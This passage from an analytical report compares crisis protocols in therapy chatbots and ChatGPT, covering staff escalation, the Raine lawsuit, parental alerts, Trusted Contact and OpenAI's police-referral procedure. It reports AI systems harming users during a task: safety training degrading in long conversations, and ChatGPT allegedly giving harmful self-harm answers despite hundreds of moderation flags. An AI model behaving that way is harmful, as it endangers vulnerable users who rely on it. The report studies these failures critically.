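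This addresses one of the consumer app's main weaknesses, because someone who knows the patient will learn about the incident and can ask about it. But Copilot does not provide an immediate response. Wysa says the record helps therapists manage crises "during the next session", which could be days away. In the company's own study, 31% of crisis incidents came between 6 p.m. and midnight and another 28.1% after midnight, when few therapists are reading their messages. It is also unclear whether the record includes flags that the patient dismissed, which might be the ones a therapist would most want to see.

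### The example user in Wysa

An adult who writes at night that they do not want to wake up tomorrow has a somewhat better chance of getting help from Wysa than from Woebot. Wysa's SOS button stays on screen and opens helplines, grounding exercises and a safety plan, but someone who is already trying to take back what they said is unlikely to press it.

A list of risk words could easily miss the message. The language model that now helps classify risk might catch it, but Wysa hasn't published any tests of such phrases. If nothing flagged the message, the conversation would continue, probably with a sympathetic reply and another question.

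If the software did flag the message, Wysa would ask whether the danger was real. A user who said they were having suicidal thoughts would get the full SOS flow, which asks whether they have contacted a helpline. This user has just written that they did not mean it, and could repeat that by tapping "You misunderstood". In the version tested in early 2026, the app would then have dropped the subject.

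No one at Wysa would have phoned, and the company would not have known whom to phone if the person was using the consumer app. A Copilot patient's therapist might have found a record of the incident at the next appointment.

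## Alongside, Sonar and Therabot: products in which staff respond

Alongside, Sonar and Therabot each let staff step in during a crisis, unlike Woebot's public app and the consumer version of Wysa. Alongside, a chatbot for schools, alerts school staff when a student discloses something serious. Human coaches send every message on Sonar. Clinicians supervised Therabot, a research chatbot from Dartmouth, throughout its clinical trial.

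### Alongside: set questions, then an alert to the school

About 200 schools in 19 US states offer Alongside to students in grades 4 to 12. Students chat with Kiwi, a cartoon llama, about subjects such as exams and arguments with friends. In its FAQ for school staff, Alongside says that what students write is confidential until they mention a "mandatory reporting topic", such as self-harm, harm to others, abuse or harassment. The app then notifies school staff. So Alongside, unlike Woebot and Wysa, has a stated response to threats against other people. A school is also well placed to act on a threat, because staff may know both the student who made it and the person threatened.

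When a chat turns to one of these subjects, the app takes the student through a structured set of questions. In an example from Common Sense Media, a tester had reached the end of the questions after confirming that they intended to harm themselves and had called 988. The app notified the tester that the school counsellor would see these answers but not the earlier chat, gave them the option to add a message, and kept the conversation open after the handover. The counsellor receives a text message linking to the full alert, and in severe cases the app also alerts guardians.

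Withholding the earlier chat protects students who have talked about things unrelated to the danger. Some US states require school staff to inform parents when a student discloses their sexual or gender identity, so a full transcript could out a student who had only asked for help with self-harm. But the counsellor then has to judge the danger from the answers to the questions alone, even if the warning signs built up over an hour of conversation.

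Most conversations trigger no alert. In Government Technology's *Alongside Builds Mental Health App for Students by Students*, a school says that staff otherwise see a dashboard of the problems students discuss most often. In one case, staff first learned from an alert that a distraught student's older sibling had died by suicide.

Alongside also closes the chat if a student sends more than 60 messages within three hours, and directs them to 988 or 911 if they need help. Common Sense Media praises this as a way of steering students towards people. It probably does that for a student who chats out of habit, but a student in distress at night is also likely to send a lot of messages, and the software can't detect anything they would have disclosed after the chat closed. It would make sense to lift the cap once an escalation has begun, but the assessors don't report whether Alongside does.

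### Sonar: a person sends every message

Students on Sonar text with "Wellbeing Coaches". Software gives the coach background on earlier conversations, suggests replies, flags possible risk and helps decide who needs a clinician, but the coach is responsible for every message. The service reaches people aged 8 to 26 through school districts and health organisations such as clinics.

The coaches have at least a bachelor's degree in psychology, social work or a similar subject, but are not licensed clinicians. Before they support anyone, they complete 40 to 60 hours of training, which includes crisis training and shadowing clinical staff. Sonar's licensed clinicians monitor conversations in real time and take over when a coach needs more experienced help.

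In a possible crisis, the coach keeps talking to the student while Sonar notifies the school and phones the emergency contact, usually the parent or guardian in the school's records. If nobody answers, Sonar notifies the local authorities. A person decides whether to phone the contact. This matters because an automatic alert to the home of a student who has just described abuse there could put the student in more danger.

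On Sonar, a person reads the message whether or not the software has flagged it, so detection doesn't depend only on a classifier. That person can also ask the follow-up question that Wysa skipped when a tester chose "You misunderstood".

### What happened in the simulated crises

For its May 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media simulated crises on both school products. On Sonar, a staff member phoned the test account's emergency contact and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure, while the tester was still in the conversation. The coach told the tester this was happening.

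The assessment's summary applies the 15-minute figure to both products, but the detailed account reports it for Sonar's simulations of disordered eating and psychosis and gives no figure for Alongside. Neither simulation was about suicide. It is still encouraging that Sonar's staff treated both as emergencies, because the consumer apps consistently missed such cases.

The assessors tested Alongside with three accounts, for students aged 8, 11 and 15. Each time, the app notified school staff, and a person followed up with the guardian and the school. In the most serious simulation, that person also began a mandated report, which US law requires certain professionals to make to the authorities when they suspect that a child is being harmed.

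This is good evidence that both protocols can work from beginning to end, and nobody has published anything comparable for Woebot or the consumer version of Wysa. It is weaker evidence about how reliably they work. Sonar had a single test account, and the assessors don't say what time of day they ran the simulations. The time could matter a lot for Alongside, whose alerts go to school employees. Common Sense Media advises parents to ask who receives the alerts and what happens after hours.

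### Weak points in the two school products

Alongside labelled the suicidal disclosure "Risk Level: None", which shows how software can weaken a response that depends on people. The counsellor can't read the earlier chat, so they have less information with which to spot a wrong label. Common Sense Media recommends that any alert about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder carry an appropriate risk level, and that only a person be able to lower it.

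Alongside also failed to alert schools consistently about eating disorders. The company told the assessors that it had since changed this, so that a message about purging, for example, now goes straight to the school without Alongside's staff reviewing it first. Common Sense Media has not confirmed the change. Elsa Friis, Alongside's director of product and clinical care, said in *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026) that the company had implemented the assessment's recommendations. These also included carrying serious disclosures over from one session to the next and creating a separate response to psychosis and mania, because sending a student to 988 is a poor fit for those conditions.

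Sonar's weak point is the coach's workload. The company says a coach has about 15 active conversations on average and may handle 30 or more within an hour at peak times. Thirty conversations in an hour would average two minutes each. They don't all need attention at once, and Sonar says it adjusts staffing when demand or severity rises. But a coach is most likely to miss a veiled remark when busiest, typically after school and on weekday evenings.

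A busy coach is also more likely to send whatever reply the software suggests. Common Sense Media warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. If coaches routinely approved suggestions without checking them, students would in effect be talking to a chatbot while everyone involved believed a person was making the decisions. Common Sense Media doesn't claim to have seen this happen. It suggests training coaches to recognise common AI errors, rewarding them for catching mistakes, and reviewing the logs. Sonar could also publish how often coaches change a suggestion before sending it, which would give schools some idea of how common the problem is.

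There are no peer-reviewed studies of Sonar. The company reports that schools using it made 33% fewer referrals to clinicians. Referrals may have fallen because coaches resolved problems early, or because coaches failed to recognise students who needed a clinician.

### Therabot's trial and the people supervising it

Unlike Woebot's public app, Therabot composes its own replies. Its developers trained it on dialogues they wrote based on established psychotherapy practice, particularly CBT. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), when Therabot detects suicidal thoughts, it prompts the user to call 911 or contact a crisis line and shows an on-screen button for doing so.

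In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list. The 106 people with Therabot received daily prompts for four weeks and could keep using it for another four. At both four and eight weeks, symptoms had fallen further in the Therabot group than among those on the waiting list. Among Therabot users with depression, the average reduction was 51%.

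Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. If each concern involved a different person, that was about one user in seven. Staff also corrected Therabot 13 times after it responded inappropriately, for instance by giving medical advice.

The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes Therabot's human oversight as the most rigorous among the studies it covers, with clinicians supervising every response. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring.

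### Why the results don't carry over to an unsupervised app

The trial tested Therabot and its supervisors together. Without the staff, some of the people involved in those 15 interventions might have pressed the button for a crisis line, and others might have done nothing. Any bad medical advice would have gone uncorrected. The trial can't show how those cases would have ended, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve a version without supervision.

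The number of interventions also does not measure how well Therabot's own detector works, because staff may have found some of the 15 concerns by reading the conversations. An unsupervised version might at least have shown a crisis line to each person the software flagged, but it would have missed any concerns that only staff found. A developer who wants to use the trial as evidence for an unsupervised app would need to report how many of the 15 the software flagged.

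Average symptom scores don't show how well the chatbot handles crises. A group of 106 people can improve substantially even if the chatbot handles two or three crises badly.

Users' bond with Therabot is another reason for caution. They rated it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist, which the Dartmouth team regards as a strength. But Common Sense Media points out that someone who feels well looked after by a chatbot may turn down a referral to a person. Staff in the trial could contact such a participant themselves, but nobody would do so in an unsupervised app.

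The researchers reached a similar conclusion. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". He added that a study team must be equipped to intervene, possibly right away.

### When staff call and nobody answers

A quick response from staff helps only if they can reach the user. The best figures on this come from Sona (not Sonar), a generative wellness chatbot. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, report on two groups of American adults recruited online. The study describes Sona's own standing safety protocol and lists a digital therapeutics company among its affiliations, so it is not an outside evaluation.

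All participants answered a standard depression questionnaire, which included a question on thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. In the second group, a language model also read each transcript after the conversation ended and looked for signs of suicidal thoughts. Reading the whole transcript can catch signs that only add up over several messages, but it delays the alert until the conversation is over. Alerts went to a team of counsellors. One of them phoned the participant, asked a short set of suicide screening questions and helped to write a safety plan if needed.

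In both groups, the team first tried to reach people an average of about 11 minutes after the alert. In the first group it reached only 25 of the 81 people who had triggered an alert (31%). In the second it added text messages and reached 73 of 172 (42%). Only one of the 71 completed screenings identified suicidal thoughts at that moment, which suggests that most people who didn't answer were not in immediate danger.

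That one participant's case shows how long the process can take even when staff have a phone number and an emergency contact. After the first alert, the participant did not respond to calls, emails or texts. Thirty days later, a second questionnaire triggered another alert. The participant replied by text, said they were having suicidal thoughts and described a concrete plan, but declined to make a safety plan. The counsellor could not reach the emergency contact and asked the county crisis service to check on the participant. Local police met the participant, who denied any intent and stayed at home.

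Many of the people the team never reached by phone kept using the app. In the first group, 48 of the 56 had at least one more conversation with its chatbot, Sona. This is an argument for Sonar's arrangement, in which the person who responds is already in the conversation and doesn't have to reach the user first.

Seven participants later gave interviews. They generally appreciated the call but were surprised by it, even some who remembered the notice that a clinician might contact them. One was uncomfortable giving emergency numbers to a stranger who had phoned unexpectedly. Developers who plan to call users should tell them so plainly at sign-up and ask for the numbers then.

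### The founder who closed his own app

Joe Braidwood and Richard Stott, a clinical psychologist, founded the AI therapy app Yara AI and shut it down in November 2025. Braidwood had concluded that an AI therapy app was too dangerous for people who were in crisis, had deep trauma or were contemplating suicide, though he wrote that AI "can be wonderful for everyday stress."

Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, reports that Yara's safeguards included strict instructions for its models, filters on users' chats and further AI to supervise the system. The company later built two modes, one for emotional support and another meant to move people out of the app and towards help as quickly as possible.

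Yara's switch between two modes needed a clear line between everyday stress and serious illness, and Braidwood's main objection was that there isn't one. People don't always know which they are experiencing, and they can move from one to the other during a conversation. He also thought language models were bad at noticing small signs that build up over time, which matches what Common Sense Media later found in consumer apps. Even when Yara switched modes correctly, it could only point the user towards help, and Lazzaro doesn't describe any staff who would have received that user.

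Braidwood's decision is weaker evidence than his argument for it. He says nothing alarming happened on Yara, which had only a few thousand users. The company had run out of money in July 2025, and an Illinois law banning AI therapy had made it harder to raise more. He says safety concerns kept him from pitching to an interested investor, so his financial and safety reasons are hard to separate. He remains optimistic about AI for mental health support, but thinks a health system or a non-profit should run it.

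### What a staff response requires

The company has to know who a user is before anyone can phone the user or a parent. Schools and researchers running trials know their users' identities from the start, while Wysa deliberately leaves users of its consumer app anonymous.

The company also needs a contact on file. Sonar can take the guardian's number from the school's records, so no one has to ask a distressed teenager for it. Consumer apps could ask for a contact's number at sign-up, as Sona did, though some people would refuse or give a false one.

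Services that rely on staff to respond must pay someone to be on duty. Sona's counsellors worked 24 hours a day, but only five days a week, and 8 of the 50 alerts that came from conversations arrived at the weekend. Staffing every hour is expensive even for a small service, and would cost far more at ChatGPT's scale.

A company can arrange all of this itself, but it can't easily provide an institution that has duties towards the user. A school has legal obligations to its students, and if a student ignores every call at night, the school's counsellor can find them the next morning. Sona's team had no such institution to rely on and had to turn to a county service and the police.

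Depending on what they have bought from Wysa, schools and counselling services can receive an alert when a user of its youth product taps through to call a crisis line, according to Prothero. Such alerts may be rare, since few people in Wysa's own crisis study chose to call a helpline.

Involving an institution may also make users less open. A student who knows that certain words will bring in the counsellor may avoid them. Simulated crises can't reveal this problem because a tester has no reason to hide anything from the school.

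### The example user in these products

The adult who writes at night that they do not want to wake up tomorrow could not use Alongside, which is for school students. They could use Sonar if they were 26 or younger and a clinic or another organisation had given them access. A coach would then read both the message and the retraction, and could ask whether they were having thoughts of suicide. If the answer was worrying, a clinician could join in and Sonar could phone the emergency contact. The coach might not reply immediately, because Sonar does not promise a live conversation. A coach with 30 other conversations might also accept the retraction and send a friendly reply suggested by the software.

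In the Therabot trial, the software might have recognised the message as suicidal and shown the button for a crisis line. If it had not, the clinicians supervising its responses might have noticed and could then have contacted the participant, though how soon they would have done so at night is unknown.

On Sona, the result would depend partly on the day. The chatbot was instructed to ask directly about safety when several indirect warning signs occurred together, and this user has given only one. The model that checks the finished transcript might still have raised an alert. In a test on conversations labelled by clinicians, it flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and 2 of the 309 with no sign of risk, but an ambiguous remark followed by a retraction fits neither group. After an alert on a weeknight, a counsellor would probably have called within the hour, though a user who had just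 taken the remark back might well not have answered.

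## ChatGPT and self-harm: helplines, human review and alerts to a chosen person

In August 2025, a suicidal ChatGPT user got a reply written by the language model and a helpline number. OpenAI has since added two ways to alert another person. Since September 2025, parents of teenagers with linked accounts have been able to receive alerts, and since May 2026, adults have been able to name a contact to receive them. Both work only if someone has set them up beforehand. An adult who hasn't named a contact still gets roughly the 2025 protocol, with replies written by a newer model.

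### Helplines, but no police

OpenAI described the earlier protocol in a post on 26 August 2025. Since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and to reply supportively. If someone expressed suicidal intent, ChatGPT would refer them to 988 in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or to a directory of helplines elsewhere.

ChatGPT has to detect that a user needs a helpline and make the referral within an ordinary reply, whereas Wysa's software passes a confirmed crisis to a script. OpenAI describes no fixed confirmation step, though ChatGPT's reply can include a question if the conversation leads to one. Classifiers then block answers that violate the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and people who have not logged in, but this doesn't bring anyone to help the user.

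In 2025, OpenAI described human review only for users who were planning to harm others, some of whom it might report to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

That is a defensible choice, because people who expected a police visit would probably stop confiding in the chatbot. But privacy is a weaker reason for telling nobody, since contact from a friend the user has chosen is very different from a police visit. OpenAI seems to have recognized this, because the same post said it was considering alerts to a designated contact. It was also considering one-click access to emergency services and a network of licensed therapists reachable through ChatGPT.

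### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In the same post, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Scripted apps don't have this problem. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly gives a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that goes against the safeguards.

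Wysa's SOS script stays the same however long the conversation runs. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far as well as its training, so a longer conversation contains more that can influence the reply. The people most exposed to this influence may also be those at greatest risk, since Ueda and colleagues found that respondents with suicidal thoughts were more likely to be heavy users.

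OpenAI has made several changes that bear on this:

- GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, gave over 25% fewer unsatisfactory responses in mental health emergencies than its predecessor, GPT-4o. A cut of that size could still leave nearly three-quarters of the bad responses in place.
- By 2 September 2025, OpenAI was sending sensitive conversations to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) with stricter safeguards. Some users complained that ChatGPT now handled them with kid gloves, according to *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage*.
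- In April 2026, OpenAI said it had strengthened how ChatGPT recognises subtle warning signs across long, high-stakes conversations.

The April change addresses what Common Sense Media called "missed breadcrumbs" in therapy apps, and OpenAI notes that such patterns can also span several conversations. But OpenAI's post announcing the change, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), is mainly about violence and gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how much better ChatGPT has become at noticing a user's slow decline towards suicide.

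### The Raine case: 377 flags

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT that eventually exceeded 650 messages a day. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on the day the company published its August post.

In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's software detected the danger he was in but did not act on it. By their count, its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. The Raines say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

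If the plaintiffs' figures are right, the main failure came after detection. One flag at 50% confidence might come from a joke or a lyric, but that can't plausibly explain 377 flags on the same account. Under the protocol OpenAI described that August, no person reviewed self-harm flags. The only response to a flag it described was for the software to block a bad answer.

The Raines also say that on his last night Adam sent a photograph showing his preparations, and that the moderation system scored it at 0% for self-harm. The system apparently scored the photograph without taking into account the months of earlier messages.

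The Raines also allege that the version of the Model Spec then in force, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, required the model to refuse self-harm requests but also to "assume best intentions", and barred it from asking users to clarify what they intended. They infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o with one harmful question at a time. The model scored 100% on self-harm instructions in those tests, but they could not have revealed a safeguard that fails after hundreds of messages.

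The Raines argue that a reasonable system would have suggested help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. Ending the discussion is questionable, because a person alone at night may have nobody else to talk to, and Common Sense Media listed it among the poor crisis responses of consumer therapy apps. ChatGPT could refuse to discuss methods but continue the conversation.

### OpenAI's answer, and where the case stands

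OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product and noted that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm.

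According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the Raines had quoted selectively from the conversations, so it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore can't check either side's account against them.

Both sides' numbers could be correct. ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and given harmful answers in between, and the Raines themselves say it sometimes added crisis resources. But OpenAI's figure is a weak defence of the protocol. Repeating the same advice is unlikely to be enough for someone who has received it 100 times and is still writing about suicide, and this protocol had no next step. The terms of use may matter in court, but they are a poor guide to safety because a crisis protocol is meant for people who ask about self-harm.

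On 30 January 2026, the Superior Court of California (2026) heard a petition to coordinate the Raine case with similar ones. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it and put the cases on hold until a trial judge took over. There were 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) and 12 according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In July, a judge was only beginning to plan how to proceed. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

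In October 2026, state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in eight state courts, alleging among other things that ChatGPT coaches users to harm themselves, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" but that no system can be perfect.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI added the first of those protections to involve another person a month after the Raines sued. Its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent and a teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts if either one sends an invitation and the other accepts. If the software detects signs that the teenager might be thinking about self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If they find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification, unless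 the parent has opted out.

Parents can't read the conversations, and the alert contains only what they need to protect the teenager. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and says it would rather alert a parent than stay silent. This is reasonable for children if the parent is safe to tell. On Sonar, a staff member judges whether the parent is safe to tell before anyone calls them. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe such a check, though its reviewers may make one in practice.

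MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported at the launch that alerts were likely to come hours after the software flagged a conversation. An alert that late can still lead to a talk at home, but it is too slow for someone in immediate danger.

A larger problem is that the alerts work only for linked accounts. The Raines say they would never have learned of ChatGPT's role if they hadn't searched Adam's devices after his death, so they might well not have known to link their accounts. A teenager can also unlink the account, although OpenAI then notifies the parent.

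A newer lawsuit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced the controls. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death, at about 2:10 a.m., and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI's parental alerts could not have reached the parents unless the family had linked accounts. If the accounts were linked, either the detector or the reviewers failed.

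In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger protections around topics such as suicide. Common Sense Media has questioned whether the protections work as intended, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. A teen version reduces the risk of a harmful answer even when no parent is involved, but only if OpenAI knows or correctly guesses the user's age.

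### If no parent answers

OpenAI has said that it may contact the authorities about a suicidal minor, but some of its statements are firmer than others. In the clearest, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote on 16 September that if a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents and, if it can't, "will contact the authorities in case of imminent harm". He said that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. ChatGPT would also refuse to discuss suicide with them, even for fiction, though it would help an adult write a story about it.

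Two weeks later, when the parental controls came out, OpenAI was still working on "the right process and circumstances" for contacting police or other emergency services. According to the Cyberbullying Research Center, OpenAI's later blueprint for teen safety says that the company "may", rather than "will", contact emergency services if it can't reach a parent and there is a credible risk of imminent harm.

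So OpenAI can in principle call the authorities, at its own discretion. None of these statements covers how many times staff try a parent first, how long they wait, how they would find a teenager whose address they don't know, or what happens when no parent's account is linked. In that last case OpenAI has no parent to try, which on a literal reading makes a call to the authorities more likely, but the decision would rest on a guess about the user's age as well as about the danger.

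The August 2025 rule still seems to apply to adults. When OpenAI described its police notifications in April 2026, it mentioned them only for an imminent and credible risk to others. For users in distress, it described crisis resources and alerts to parents. It also promised one addition for adults, which arrived in May 2026.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature on 7 May. Together with the help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it gives a fuller account of the protocol than most companies publish:

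1. The user opts in by naming one adult in ChatGPT's settings. An email address is compulsory and a phone number optional.
2. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't reply, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated monitoring looks for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. When it finds one, ChatGPT informs the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
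5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short alert by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the app.

The alert gives only the general reason, that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, and asks the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the chat. OpenAI's sample alert also states that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe and should call emergency services if they fear immediate danger. OpenAI thus leaves any decision to involve emergency services to someone who knows the user.

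In the fourth step, ChatGPT notifies the user but, unlike Wysa, does not ask whether the software was right. The user cannot stop a reviewer from seeing the flagged conversation, even if they regret it. OpenAI promises that nobody will review the conversation or alert the contact unless this notice appears. Users therefore know when a stranger may be reading, which few other products make so clear.

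The notice's drawback is that it gives a person who doesn't want help up to an hour's warning, and users can remove their contact in the settings at any time. OpenAI doesn't explain whether removing the contact during the review cancels the alert. Some users will also learn from the first notice which kinds of remarks to avoid. Still, a secret alert would be worse, because a user who discovered it might never trust the product or their contact again.

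An hour is slower than the response at Sonar and Sona, where staff typically began phoning within about 15 minutes. The hour is also only a target for the review, and doesn't include the time the contact needs to see the message, which may be an email at 3 a.m., and decide what to do with very little information. Each account has only one contact, so there is nobody else to alert if that person is asleep, abroad or no longer a friend.

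OpenAI says Trusted Contact does not replace emergency services, crisis lines or professional care. It is closer to the fourth step of the Stanley-Brown safety plan, asking family or close friends for help, except that the software can send the request when the user feels unable to. OpenAI does not describe any part of the feature that matches the plan's other steps, such as recognising warning signs or making the surroundings safer.

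### Finding the setting before a crisis

None of this helps someone who has not enrolled, and many users may not know they can. NPR (2026) reported in September that its reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a prompt about Trusted Contact. A colleague created a new account and saw no mention of it during sign-up. When the NPR team asked ChatGPT about the feature, it first suggested they might be thinking of another app.

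The feature also doesn't work in voice mode, though OpenAI says it is working on that. A company spokesperson told NPR that adoption had been "good" but gave no figures. She also said ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts and seems significantly distressed.

That is late to ask, because the person must still choose a friend, send an invitation and wait for an answer, and OpenAI will send no alert until the friend accepts. An invitation that arrives in the middle of the night might prompt a perceptive friend to call anyway, but only by luck. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI could do this during sign-up, as doctors' offices do with emergency contacts. The drawback would be one more screen, which most people would skip.

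Even a prominent invitation would not persuade everyone to name a contact. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, whose organisation runs peer support groups, told NPR that members who had experienced suicidal thoughts wanted something like this, so that they could choose a contact while thinking clearly. But people in a support group have already told someone, so they may be more willing than others to name a contact. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Someone who believes that is unlikely to nominate a friend to receive alerts.

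Lockman wants research on the feature's effects before she accepts that it saves lives. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. This guidance is good support for the idea behind the feature, but it is not evidence that a brief automated message protects people in the same way.

### An assistant with more human backup than a therapy app

For adults who have enrolled, ChatGPT now includes human review and outside notification. Woebot's public app never had either, and the consumer version of Wysa lacks both unless the user takes up its human coaching. This is strange because clinicians helped design Woebot and Wysa for people in distress, while most people use ChatGPT for something else.

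The comparison also weakens the argument that outside help is impractical when users are anonymous or apps are distributed directly to consumers. The user supplies one email address and the contact agrees to be alerted, so OpenAI doesn't need a school's records or a guardian's number.

But ChatGPT does less than the therapy apps in other respects. Wysa builds a safety plan with the user and checks whether they have contacted a helpline. Woebot's replies were written in advance, so its safeguards could not weaken after hundreds of messages. OpenAI's reviewers decide whether to send an alert, but they are not a clinical service like Sona's counsellors or the staff behind Therabot's trial, and OpenAI describes no conversation between them and the user.

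Much like the consumer apps, ChatGPT ultimately gives adults without a trusted contact a phone number to call. Most adults with ChatGPT accounts probably haven't set up a trusted contact, since NPR found the feature hard to come across. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT, so the default protocol matters far more than the optional one.

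### The example user in ChatGPT

Suppose first that an adult with no trusted contact writes at night that they do not want to wake up tomorrow. ChatGPT might recognise the remark, since OpenAI says it trains the model on indirect signs as well as explicit ones. It might ask what the user meant, which would be better than Woebot's offer of a list. It might also show 988, though in 2025 OpenAI said it referred users who expressed suicidal intent, and this message expresses none. When the user writes that they did not mean it, no script determines the reply, so the model could gently ask about thoughts of suicide, as someone using the Columbia screener would, or accept the retraction and change the subject. OpenAI describes no step at which its staff would read the exchange, and nobody else would hear about it.

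Even if the user had enrolled a friend months earlier, the outcome could easily be the same. The monitoring is meant to detect serious safety concerns, and a wish not to wake up that the user takes back a moment later may well fall below that threshold. In that case, the user would see no notice and the friend would receive no alert.

If earlier messages had made the remark look more serious, ChatGPT would tell the user that OpenAI might contact the friend, and suggest how the user could start a conversation with the friend themselves. A reviewer would then read the retraction along with the other messages, probably within the hour. The friend might get a text message without details before morning, and would have to decide whether to ring.

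## ChatGPT and threats to others: human review and referral to the police

OpenAI tells the police about some users who seem likely to hurt someone else, but not about suicidal adults. Unlike Trusted Contact, which users have to turn on, this part of the protocol applies to everyone. OpenAI's staff may read a conversation that contains a possible threat, close the account and pass the case to the police.

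### From an automated flag to a police report

OpenAI set out the procedure in April 2026:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, scan what users write and how they behave for signs of violence.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of OpenAI's rules, or ask for a more detailed review.
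3. If the user has broken the rules on violence, OpenAI aims to ban them immediately. It may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.
4. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

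Most cases that lead to a ban end at the third step. OpenAI's account of the procedure omits the structured criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much a named target counts compared with, say, access to a weapon.

The procedure has no confirmation step, which makes sense because someone planning an attack would deny the plan. OpenAI also doesn't mention notifying the user before a reviewer reads the conversation, although it promises to do so under Trusted Contact. A banned user can appeal, and according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company reverses its decision if the appeal succeeds, but it can't undo a police visit.

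### From "may refer" to "we notify"

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, it had changed the wording to "we notify law enforcement". OpenAI still decides which risks are imminent and credible, so it keeps most of its discretion despite the firmer wording.

A more important change is that OpenAI's criteria now allow for a user who never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. Few attackers are likely to type out all three, so a rule that required them would miss many real threats. But with less explicit evidence, it is harder to tell an attacker from a novelist or an angry employee.

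Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, doubts that current technology can reliably make this distinction. He argues that only patterns across several sessions can identify a credible threat, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*. OpenAI's reviewers look for such patterns, but only after the software has flagged something.

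### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself.

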